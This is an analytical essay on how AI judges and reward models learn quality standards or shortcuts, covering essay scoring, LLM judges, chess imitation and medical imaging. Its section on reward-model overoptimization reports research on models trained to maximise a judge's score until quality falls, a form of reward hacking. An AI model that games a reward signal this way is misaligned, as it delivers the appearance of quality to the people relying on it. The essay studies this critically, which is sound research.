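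Nobody knows whether these ideas were scientifically better, because no scientist rated them and nobody carried them out, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The three voting models also predicted the same thing as the reward model, which paper would have more citations, so Scientific Thinker may have learned what makes an abstract sound likely to be cited. The researchers defend the vote on the grounds that the same three models picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But those abstracts described finished work, and the people who wrote them had not been trained to win such comparisons.

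### One scientist's taste

A field's record combines the judgements of many people who may want different things. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, try to learn what a single researcher wants. They assume that researchers can agree about the properties of a proposal and still disagree about how much each property is worth. A language model scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. The researcher's preference between proposals A and B is then

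U = Σ wₖ (sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)) + adjustments,

where sₖ is a proposal's score on criterion k and wₖ is the weight that this researcher gives to it. She prefers A if U is positive.

Suppose proposal A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, proposal B scores 1 and 2, and they are equal on everything else. A researcher with weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.3 for generality gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 and chooses A. A colleague with weights of 0.2 and 0.7 gets −0.3 and chooses B. If the field is evenly divided between people like these two, its record will show A and B as equal, although each researcher might give the same answer every time. This is close to what Hume called blameless disagreement. The adjustments handle preferences that fixed weights can't express, such as valuing novelty only when the proposal also includes a way to test it.

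Since few researchers will make hundreds of comparisons, the system starts from weights meant to represent the field and adjusts them. Fan and colleagues used what happened after each proposal to find these starting weights and improve the scoring. During training, a second language model receives the finished paper, the later literature and the citations, identifies why the scoring model misjudged the proposal, and revises the scoring model's written instructions. A check removes any revision that reveals outcomes. When the system judges a new proposal, it uses the revised instructions but has no information about the proposal's outcome.

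Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. The score is the share of test comparisons that the system gets right in both orders, with more weight on those where the researcher was confident. The system scored 0.693, while language models prompted with the same 15 comparisons, or with a profile based on them, scored 0.524 at best. Some of that gap probably comes from requiring the right answer in both orders. The system's formula always gives opposite values for A against B and B against A, so its choice stays the same when the order changes, but a prompted model's choice can change.

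Fan and colleagues say that their method captures sharply different tastes, but their average results give little support for this. The field's weights alone scored 0.680, before the system had learned anything about the individual, and personalisation improved on that by about one of the 70 test comparisons. A smaller language model gained more from the personal data, rising from 0.538 to 0.613, but its score went from 0.648 to 0.599 to 0.613 over the last two comparisons, so the measurement is very noisy. However, two of the researchers did make opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, and the personalised system recovered more of those conflicts than changing the weights alone did.

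The "field" in this comparison is also partly artificial, because its preferences came from a panel of language models that had been given the research outcomes, not from a vote among quantum researchers. Fan and colleagues also applied the same personalisation to the citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues, which then scored 0.644. The choice of starting standard therefore affected the score more than the 15 personal comparisons did.

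They also built the full system into a tool for exploring proposals, which 20 researchers from four fields used. Where the system's ranking differed from that of a language model prompted with the same history, researchers engaged more with the system's choice 68% of the time, excluding cases of equal engagement. The trial did not include a ranking by the field's weights alone, so the researchers may have been responding to a better general standard rather than to their own.

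## Whether the model has learned the standard or its usual signs

The models that predicted a journal's tier may have learned what a good research idea looks like, or only which subjects each journal publishes. Any model trained to judge quality may similarly have learned a shortcut, a feature that tends to accompany quality in the training data but is not part of it. Length is an example in school essays. Able students tend to write more in the time allowed, but an examiner would not give a higher mark for copying out a paragraph twice.

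High agreement with experts on ordinary essays can't rule out a shortcut. Suppose the better of two essays is also the longer one in 90% of an examination board's pairs. One scorer always picks the better essay and another always picks the longer. An examiner picks the better essay 80% of the time, whatever the lengths. The scorer that uses quality then agrees with her on 80% of pairs, and the scorer that counts words agrees with her on

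0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

A second examiner, as good as the first, would agree with her on only 68%. By this measure, counting words beats a qualified colleague.

The two scorers differ only on the tenth of pairs in which the shorter essay is better. On those pairs, the scorer that judges quality agrees with the examiner 80% of the time, and the word counter agrees 20% of the time. A scorer that judges quality but makes random mistakes on one pair in ten would average 74% agreement over all pairs, the same as the word counter, so a board that knows only the average can't tell the two apart.

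The difference matters once length stops being a reliable sign of quality. This could happen if students learn that longer writing gets higher scores, if the board uses the model on another kind of writing, or if a developer trains a second model to write whatever gets high scores.

### Nonsense essays

Page deliberately relied on measurable stand-ins for quality, which he called "proxes". He tried to simulate the teachers' judgements and left what he considered a true analysis of the essay for later. In 1995 he still told Education Week that "the proxes do a good job". The same article mentioned that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Some of his stand-ins measured the student's habits as much as the essay. When the same students wrote two essays about a month apart, the average word lengths of the two correlated at 0.62.

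Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes an attempt to produce the usual signs of a good essay without the quality. In 2014 he and three undergraduates wrote BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a long essay of pure nonsense, over four weekly meetings. One essay begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." All four scoring programs the group could access gave BABEL's essays high marks.

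Perelman then paid for practice versions of the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools. He submitted 38 nonsense essays, which e-rater marked on a scale of 1 to 6. None scored below 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit. Perelman reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random.

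The scores make sense given what e-rater measured. It scored vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words. According to Perelman, it scored organisation and development by the number of paragraphs and their average length. He compares this to guessing that someone is well read because their house has a large library. The guess is usually right, but it can be wrong because an interior decorator may have bought the books for show.

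Thirty-eight essays submitted by a critic show that e-rater's agreement with examiners on genuine essays was no evidence that it responded to meaning, though they don't show that it ranked genuine essays badly.

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which makes e-rater, responded by building a detector for BABEL's essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), they report that a scoring system can flag these essays without any adverse effect on a large set of essays written in good faith. They also concede that BABEL is only one way to game a scorer, and urge developers to make their systems cover more of what good writing involves. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) patented the method.

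Perelman answered that candidates can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise rare words and learn to pad. The detector screens out some essays but doesn't change the scoring rule, and Perelman pointed out that the newer e-rater still gave the nonsense moderate to high scores even though the detector flagged it. In one set of 20,000 nonsense essays, about three-quarters received a 5.

Real candidates' scores show signs of the same problem. On one task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. The test makers' researchers suggested that coaching schools had taught candidates to memorise long, well-written passages, which human raters may have recognised as slightly off the topic. Perelman suggests another cause, that e-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the". On either explanation, features that usually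 accompany good writing no longer did so for one group of candidates.

### High agreement and a false finding

A language model would presumably notice that BABEL's sentences mean nothing, but it can still make errors that don't show up in an overall agreement figure. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows this with 860 essays on four topics by American students who were learning English. Trained raters had given all four topics nearly the same average score, between 3.06 and 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. Arawjo had six small language models score every essay and averaged their scores.

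Suppose a researcher wants to know whether students write better on some topics than others. She checks the models in the usual way, by comparing their scores with those of two human raters on 30 random essays per topic. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. She then runs a standard significance test on the models' scores for all 860 essays and finds a clear difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The human raters' scores for the same essays show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06.

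She would not have found the problem by choosing different essays for the check. The median kappa over 300 random draws was 0.63. Kappa compares the models' errors with the differences between individual essays, and a shift of 0.15 points is tiny next to those differences. But the average of about 200 essays is precise enough for a significance test to detect it.

Arawjo also simulated deliberately biased judges and found that the risk of a false finding often peaked at high agreement. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at a kappa of about 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to the normal 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a poor judge's random errors mask its bias, while a precise judge shows the same bias consistently. The risk stayed at 5% for unbiased judges at every level of agreement, so high agreement isn't harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that a judge is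 unbiased.

In another example, which uses invented data, the judge is biased towards longer feedback. A student changes a chatbot's instructions so that its feedback on practice interviews is plainer. The new feedback is better by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorter, and the judge takes off about as much for the shortness as it adds for the improvement. It reports a difference of −0.08 points. Its agreement with the human scores, measured by the intraclass correlation, is still high, at 0.83.

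Researchers can correct for such a bias without knowing its cause. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and for an average it amounts to

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the items that people also scored.

The method also widens the margin of error, because the second term comes from a small sample. In the interview example, 15 human scores for each version moved the estimate from −0.08 to 1.43. For the essays on four topics, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31), and over the 300 draws it gave a false alarm 5% of the time.

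A biased judge can still save work when researchers use it this way. If people score n of the N items in each group, and the judge's scores correlate with theirs at ρ, the human scores are worth about

n / (1 − ρ² (1 − n/N))

scores without the judge's help. With 30 of roughly 215 essays per topic and ρ² = 0.42, that comes to 47. The correction requires a random choice of essays for the human raters, and it repairs only group averages. A student whose own essay the judge underrated gets no help from it.

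### Judges that agree with one another

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that when language models agree in their judgements of the same work, the agreement rests largely on surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. This matters to a developer who has no human scores and relies on agreement between models instead. They had 32 language models carry out 100 writing tasks, and asked Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to score the results. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces of writing correlated at 0.72.

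One task was an investor pitch for a Chinese education company. The pitch promised fast growth from for-profit after-school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, and both praised its professional look. The researchers then had each model write down background knowledge on the subject, list biases that might affect its scoring, and write its own rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

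The researchers repeated this procedure on texts by two of the models. Agreement between the judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on DeepSeek-R1's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 on Qwen3-235B's. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had agreed mainly because they all rewarded the same surface features.

The pitch is a convincing example, but average agreement may instead have fallen because the judges, which had previously shared one rubric, now each wrote their own. Two examiners with different rubrics will agree less even if both know the subject well. The paper's follow-up experiment supports this explanation. When the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings, such as "Structure" and "Creativity", their scores correlated at 0.54 and 0.70, not far from the original levels. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures, 0.43 and 0.22,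 for agreement on DeepSeek-R1's texts under separate rubrics.

Song and colleagues point out that subject knowledge raised agreement by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, but lowered it by 0.06 in literature. If the procedure had only added noise, agreement should have fallen in every field. Perhaps knowledge makes judges agree more where a profession has settled rules and less where it doesn't. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the large overall fall, because the changes in finance and politics lay between them.

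The study had no human scores, so it can't show that the judges became more accurate when they agreed less. Its best-supported result is that a shared rubric by itself produces a good deal of agreement. A board that reports how well its judges agree should therefore say whether they used the same rubric.

### Counselling judged across three collections

A shortcut that works in one collection may fail in another, so good results on new material are evidence that the model isn't relying on one. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, tested this with three collections, totalling 195 practice conversations from one university. Medical students talked to a patient worried about a tick bite in the first and to a parent hesitating about a baby's vaccination in the second, while trainee teachers talked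 to a parent about school in the third. Experts rated the overall impression each student made, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5, and each rating the model had to predict came from a single expert.

Four prompted judges, built from three small language models, read the transcript and score qualities such as empathy, structure and paraphrasing. Many of these qualities come from the forms the experts used, but the judges never receive an expert's rating. A simple regression learns to predict the expert's overall rating from the judges' 26 scores, together with measurements such as pitch, gaze and smiling. The researchers trained the regression on two collections and tested it on the third, then compared it with a version trained and tested within the same collection.

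| Collection tested | Conversations | Trained on the other two | Trained within the collection | Reliability of one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick bites | 57 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Vaccination | 53 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Parents and teachers | 85 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The second and third numerical columns are Spearman correlations with the expert's rating. They average 0.53 for training on the other collections and 0.42 for training within the collection under test. Part of that gap comes from the amount of data, since the other two collections together are larger than that one. When the researchers used only the four judges' scores and compared both versions on the same small batches of conversations, the gap shrank to 0.006. This is still a strong result for transfer, because ratings from other courses were about as useful as a course's own.

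For the parent–teacher conversations, the system's correlation with the experts is about 82% of the highest value the experts' reliability allows. For the medical conversations, it is about 55%. In both medical collections, the system agreed with the expert more closely than the person playing the patient or parent did (0.49 against 0.33, and 0.52 against 0.47).

Simple surface features can't account for this. Counts such as words per minute, number of questions and share of speaking time transferred at 0.06 or less, and the measurements of voice and face at 0.16. They also did badly within each collection, where none exceeded 0.15, so the experiment gives no example of a shortcut that works on familiar material but fails on new material.

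Better evidence came from a microphone failure in the vaccination collection. It left both speakers on one recording, and the software attributed 16% of the segments to the wrong person. Correcting the speaker labels raised the four judges' correlation with the experts from 0.40 to 0.49. Judges that relied only on general vocabulary or the length of the conversation would not have improved, so these judges depended at least partly on who had said what.

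The three collections aren't fully independent. The two medical ones used the same rating form and shared one rater, though transfer between medicine and teaching was better than between the two medical collections. The researchers also tested the prompt wording against some expert ratings, which may have helped slightly. All the conversations were role-plays at a single university. The experts there may share a taste for certain textbook phrases, for example, and a model that had learned that taste instead of the standard would also pass this test.

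### When another model writes for the judge

A judge's flaws matter most when it serves as a reward model. Few students write long, empty essays, but a model trained on rewards from a judge that favours length can produce any number of them. Over-optimisation is the stage at which raising the judge's score makes the work worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more verdicts than people could supply, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these choices and used them to improve the answers of a language model from the GPT-3 series. During this process, they could track the answers' scores from both the small reward model and the gold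 model.

They improved the answers either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the answers from where they started by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for its square root, they found that these curves fitted the gold model's score:

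best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain is lost. Both depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. The other peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values, best-of-n selection gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
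| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the reward model's highest-scoring answer among 60,000 is hardly better than its highest-scoring answer among four. The researchers chose the form of the curve using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit new runs with up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Each extra point on its score then brings 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 points of quality on average, so average quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A fall requires something else, such as a shortcut, a feature that accompanied quality in the training answers but stops doing so in the answers that score highest.

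Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point did no more than stopping earlier would have done. The models are now very old, and the gold model was itself a learned judge. If it shared a shortcut with the small reward models, that shortcut would have counted as quality, so the curves may understate what human raters would have noticed.

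*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because the models began to rely on other shortcuts.

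Nobody can yet tell a board how many more expert judgements it needs to postpone the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data. The quality of the judgements may matter too. In a small experiment by Song and colleagues, quality peaked after 400 training steps with preferences from ordinary language-model judges, but was sustained up to step 1,200 with preferences from judges that had first written down their subject knowledge. The study had no human ratings, so its measure of quality can't have come from people either.

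### Reward models trained on writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on paragraphs that language models had produced and professional writers had edited. The writers edited 1,282 paragraphs, making about eight changes to each, such as removing a cliché or an unnecessary explanation. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers used 1,000 of these examples to train models both to predict the scores and to pick the edited version over the original.

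In every training pair, the worse text is the one a machine wrote alone. A model could therefore do well by recognising machine writing, even if it couldn't judge writing in general. The researchers tested their models on five collections of paired texts, where guessing would score 50%. They also ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text with no training in quality, on the same pairs. The table also includes o3, an OpenAI model that later ones have since replaced.

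| Texts compared | Best trained model | AI-text detector | o3, only prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine writing | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Stories, some by people and some by models | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| Machine drafts and experts' edits of them | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Two passages by people | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
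| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The detector averaged 65% on this benchmark, so a judge can get that much right just by spotting machine writing. The trained model's near-perfect score on the first row is not evidence of taste, because the detector did just as well. Prompted models can instead prefer machine writing. GPT-4o nearly always chose the machine's version in those pairs, picking the better text only 7.5% of the time.

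The most informative pairs are those written entirely by people, which match a passage by an award-winning author with an imitation by a creative writing student. The detector did no better than chance on these pairs, but the trained model scored 67.3%, so it had learned something besides how to spot machine text. However, o3 did equally well without the training, which suggests that the writers' edits taught the model little about human prose that a general model hadn't already learned. The 300 pairs also appear to come from only 50 writing prompts, so the results are less certain than they would be with 300 independent pairs.

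On the writers' own edits, the trained model beat the detector by 16 points. The model may have learned to notice the faults that the writers removed. Clichés are typical of machine writing, but writers dislike them in anybody's prose, so a model that marks them down is applying part of the standard. It has learned a shortcut if it fails to mark down clichés in human writing or marks down original phrasing in machine writing.

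The researchers then had experts test the reward model's selections. They took 100 machine-written drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing text, and used a model trained on the writers' edits to produce 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the texts in sets of three, with three writers ranking each set. Each set contained the original draft, the edited version that the reward model scored highest, and a random edited version from those that scored no lower than the draft. The average ranks were 1.58 for the reward model's choice, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

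The writers clearly preferred the selected text, and the random edit shows that they weren't just preferring edited text. They also agreed with the reward model more often when its scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Overall, the experts and the model agreed on 66% of pairs.

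The experiment shows that the reward model was useful for choosing among 20 versions, but it doesn't show whether the model would stay useful under reinforcement learning or a choice among thousands, which optimize more strongly for its scores. To teach a later version of the model about good human prose, the researchers added 180 passages by published writers and scored them 10 or 7.5 according to who had written them. This version rated human authors well above every language model. Their writing may be better, or the model may have learned from the added passages that human writing gets high marks.

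### Telling the standard from the shortcut

Matched pairs are the most direct check when a board suspects a particular shortcut. To test for reliance on length, the board picks pairs of essays that are equally long but that examiners consider unequal in quality. In the example with the word counter, the scorer that uses quality agrees with an examiner on 80% of such pairs, while the word counter agrees on about half by chance. Fifty pairs are enough to tell the two scorers apart, since the first should agree on about 40 and the second on about 25. Even fewer are needed if the shorter essay in each pair is the better one. But matching rules out only the features that the board thought to match, and matching on too many removes real differences in quality, because a good argument takes some length to develop.

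Testing the model on a new genre can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. A model trained to judge argumentative essays can mark short stories or lab reports, as the counselling system went from tick bites to school problems. Success is more informative than failure, because if the scores stop matching the experts', the model may have relied on a shortcut, or the experts in the new genre may want something different. The board can find out which by asking examiners from the old genre to mark some of the new work. If they agree with the new genre's experts and the model doesn't, the fault is in the model.

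The board can also change an essay's surface without changing its substance, for example by adding repetition or replacing plain words with rare ones. A sound judge should then give the same score or a lower one. In the opposite test, the board keeps the surface but damages the substance by reversing the conclusion or putting the sentences in random order, which would hardly have changed a score from Page's program. Examiners should mark the altered essays too, because a supposedly harmless change may spoil the rhythm, and they may not notice damage that the board meant to be serious.

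If a judge will guide another model's writing, none of these checks can replace a panel of experts who did not supply the training judgements. The panel should mark the texts without knowing which ones the judge selected or how it scored them. Spangher and colleagues' comparison of generated stories had no such panel. A board could have its judge pick the best of 4, 20, 150 and 1,000 essays on the same question, then send all the winners to the panel in random order. The judge's scores for the winners will rise as the number of essays increases. If the panel's marks level off after 20, the board should not have the judge choose from more than 20 essays, and the winners from the 1,000 are the best place to look for the shortcut.

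## When the model outdoes its teachers, and when the experts are wrong

A fresh panel of examiners can correct a model trained to judge quality only where the examiners are right and the model is wrong. Sometimes the model is right and the examiners are wrong. Developers sometimes claim that a model trained on experts' judgements is better than the experts, even though the experts supplied the answers it learned from. This claim can mean three different things.

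A model may be more consistent than one expert. An examiner who marks the same essay in March and in June may give it a 6 and then a 7, while a fixed formula returns the same mark both times. Consistency is worth little by itself, because a program that gives every essay a 5 is also consistent.

A model may match the experts' consensus more closely than a single expert does. Uehara's fluency scorer agreed with the average of about 80 raters more closely than most of those raters did, and Gong and colleagues' models were better than journal editors at identifying the tier of journal that had published an article. But these comparisons treat the consensus as correct, so they can't reveal errors in it.

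A model may instead be better than the experts at predicting an outcome that neither it nor they decided, such as a biopsy result or a bankruptcy. Only an outcome of this kind can show that the experts were wrong about the matter itself and didn't just disagree with their colleagues. A model can predict outcomes better than the experts it imitates without having learned from outcomes, because it is more consistent than they are.

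### Models of clinical judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed diagnoses that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, with roughly half in each group. All had taken the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that yields a profile of scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at 11 scores for each patient and rated on an 11-step scale how psychotic the profile seemed.

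Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist. It was a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with the weights that best predicted that psychologist's own ratings. The hospitals' diagnoses played no part in choosing the weights, so each formula was a very simple learned judge with one teacher. Finally, he correlated both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses:

| | Psychologists' ratings | Formulas fitted to those ratings |
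|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 cases. The result held for new patients. Formulas fitted to half of the profiles and tested on the other half were more accurate than the psychologists just as often, and formulas fitted to only a tenth of the profiles were still more accurate 72% of the time.

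An equation from research on human judgement shows where the gain comes from:

psychologist's accuracy = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G Rₑ.

Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores, and Rₛ is the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and her own formula. G is the correlation between that best weighted sum and her formula. C is the correlation between the part of the diagnoses that the best weighted sum doesn't explain and the part of her ratings that her formula doesn't explain. For the typical psychologist, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08.

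The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. The psychologist's ratings stray from her own formula, which cuts that to 0.24. Some of the straying comes from boredom, fatigue or distraction and only lowers accuracy. The rest reflects real knowledge that a weighted sum can't express, such as what it means when two scores are high together. This knowledge raises her accuracy to about 0.29, still slightly below the formula's.

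By contrast, a formula fitted to the average of all 29 psychologists did slightly worse than the average itself. Averaging had already cancelled out most of their inconsistency, so the formula had little noise to remove, and it still discarded their subtler knowledge. The group average also beat the typical formula fitted to one psychologist, but it required every psychologist to rate every patient.

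Goldberg also looked for a way to find the best psychologist without using the diagnoses, and found that agreement with the group was an unreliable guide. The formulas of psychologists close to the group average did about as well as the average, while those of psychologists further from it did either much better or much worse. Cultural consensus theory would have given all the psychologists far from the average low competence scores, including the ones whose formulas were best.

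Later reviews suggest that the gain is real but small for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting share prices to forecasting hail. The formulas were more accurate than the people on 42 of the tasks, and their correlation with the right answer was higher by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23 on a smaller set of tasks, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on the method. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* had already argued that uncorrected studies understate the gain.

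A working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), helps explain why experts benefit less than novices. On 27 tasks with expert judges, the average gain was only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. The experts were somewhat more consistent to begin with. Their C also averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, so a formula fitted to an expert discards more useful knowledge. A modern neural network can learn combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, so with enough examples it should keep more of the expert's knowledge while still removing the inconsistency.

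Errors that the judges share survive the modelling, as Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965 in a passage that Goldberg quotes.

### Chess players and their imitators

Chess shows this limit clearly because game results measure skill without anyone's opinion. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data contained neither ratings nor the rules. The models learned to continue the text of a game, and then each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from, but the third did not surpass its teachers.

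The gain depends on how the model picks its moves. Suppose 40% of the players find the right move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model that has learned this perfectly gives the right move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.1. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it is right 40% of the time, the same as its teachers' average. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a perfect imitator of a mixed group performs at the group's average, so it can't beat the group's best member. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position.

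Developers can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature. In the usual version, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the right move's share rises from 40% to 73%, and at 0.25 it rises to 98%. At temperatures close to zero, the model always plays the move with the highest probability, which amounts to a vote among its teachers.

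The models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and improved the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of that improvement came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders.

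If the 60% who go wrong all make the same blunder, lowering the temperature makes the model play that blunder every time, so it does worse than the average player.

Zhang and colleagues think that too little variety is also why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated one who makes random mistakes. He makes mistakes because he lacks certain ideas, which other players at his level also lack. In common positions, the moves did vary less as the rating limit rose. But this comparison covers only three models, and it leaves out most positions in the middle of a game because they occur only once. The researchers also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

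A learned judge that minimises squared error already predicts the examiners' average mark, so it doesn't need a low temperature. Temperature matters when a language model writes an essay or samples a mark from the probabilities it has learned.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the condition with simulated experts, so that they could control what each one got wrong. They invented many facts, such as who held which job, and gave each expert true beliefs about a random share of them and false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, an old language model, on paragraphs generated from these beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On any given question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. A pass/fail verdict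 has only one wrong answer, so examiners have to be right more than half the time for a vote to help.

People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still outdo everyone it learned from if people mostly write about what they know. With two experts, the one who is better on a question must also tend to answer it more often. An examination board could apply this by giving history essays to examiners who know history. If it assigned essays at random, a historian's mark on an essay with a historical error would count no more than any other examiner's.

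The researchers say a model could also outdo its teachers by combining facts that different experts know. If one expert knows who composed a piece and another knows where that composer was born, a model that has learned both facts may be able to say where the piece's composer was born. A similar case in judging quality might be an essay that needs one examiner to judge its science and another to judge its style. It is an open question whether a model trained on both examiners' judgements would combine their strengths in this way.

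### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Neither the psychologists' formulas nor the chess models could correct a mistake that all their teachers made. A study of knee X-rays avoided this problem by using a different teacher.

Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and is based on visible signs such as bony growths and a narrowed joint. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain on average than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade leaves out.

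Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* summarises the design. The images came from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others. During training the network also learned to predict 19 features of the kind radiologists look for, so it still relied partly on expert knowledge.

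The researchers measured how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients whose knees were equally bad. It shrank by 9% when they judged severity by the radiologists' grade and by 43% when they used the network's score. The second reduction is 4.7 times the first, with a margin of error from about 3 to 12. The pattern was similar for patients with low incomes or little education. The benefit depended on training the network on a diverse group of patients.

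The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grade did not capture. Agreement among radiologists would not have revealed this, because they all applied the same scale. *Can Additional Patient Information Improve the Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning* reports a model from 2020 that learned to assign the Kellgren–Lawrence grade about as well as a radiologist. That is a success by the standards of most studies in this field, but such a model would presumably miss whatever the scale leaves out.

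It is less clear that the radiologists were wrong. Their grade describes visible damage, and they may have described it correctly. The mistake is to treat the grade as a full measure of what makes a knee hurt, for instance when a surgeon uses it to decide who needs a new joint. Pain reports are also judgements, although the patient is best placed to make them. And a network that could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray could narrow the gap without finding any cause of pain in the knee. One way to check for this is to test whether its scores predict pain separately among Black patients and among other patients.

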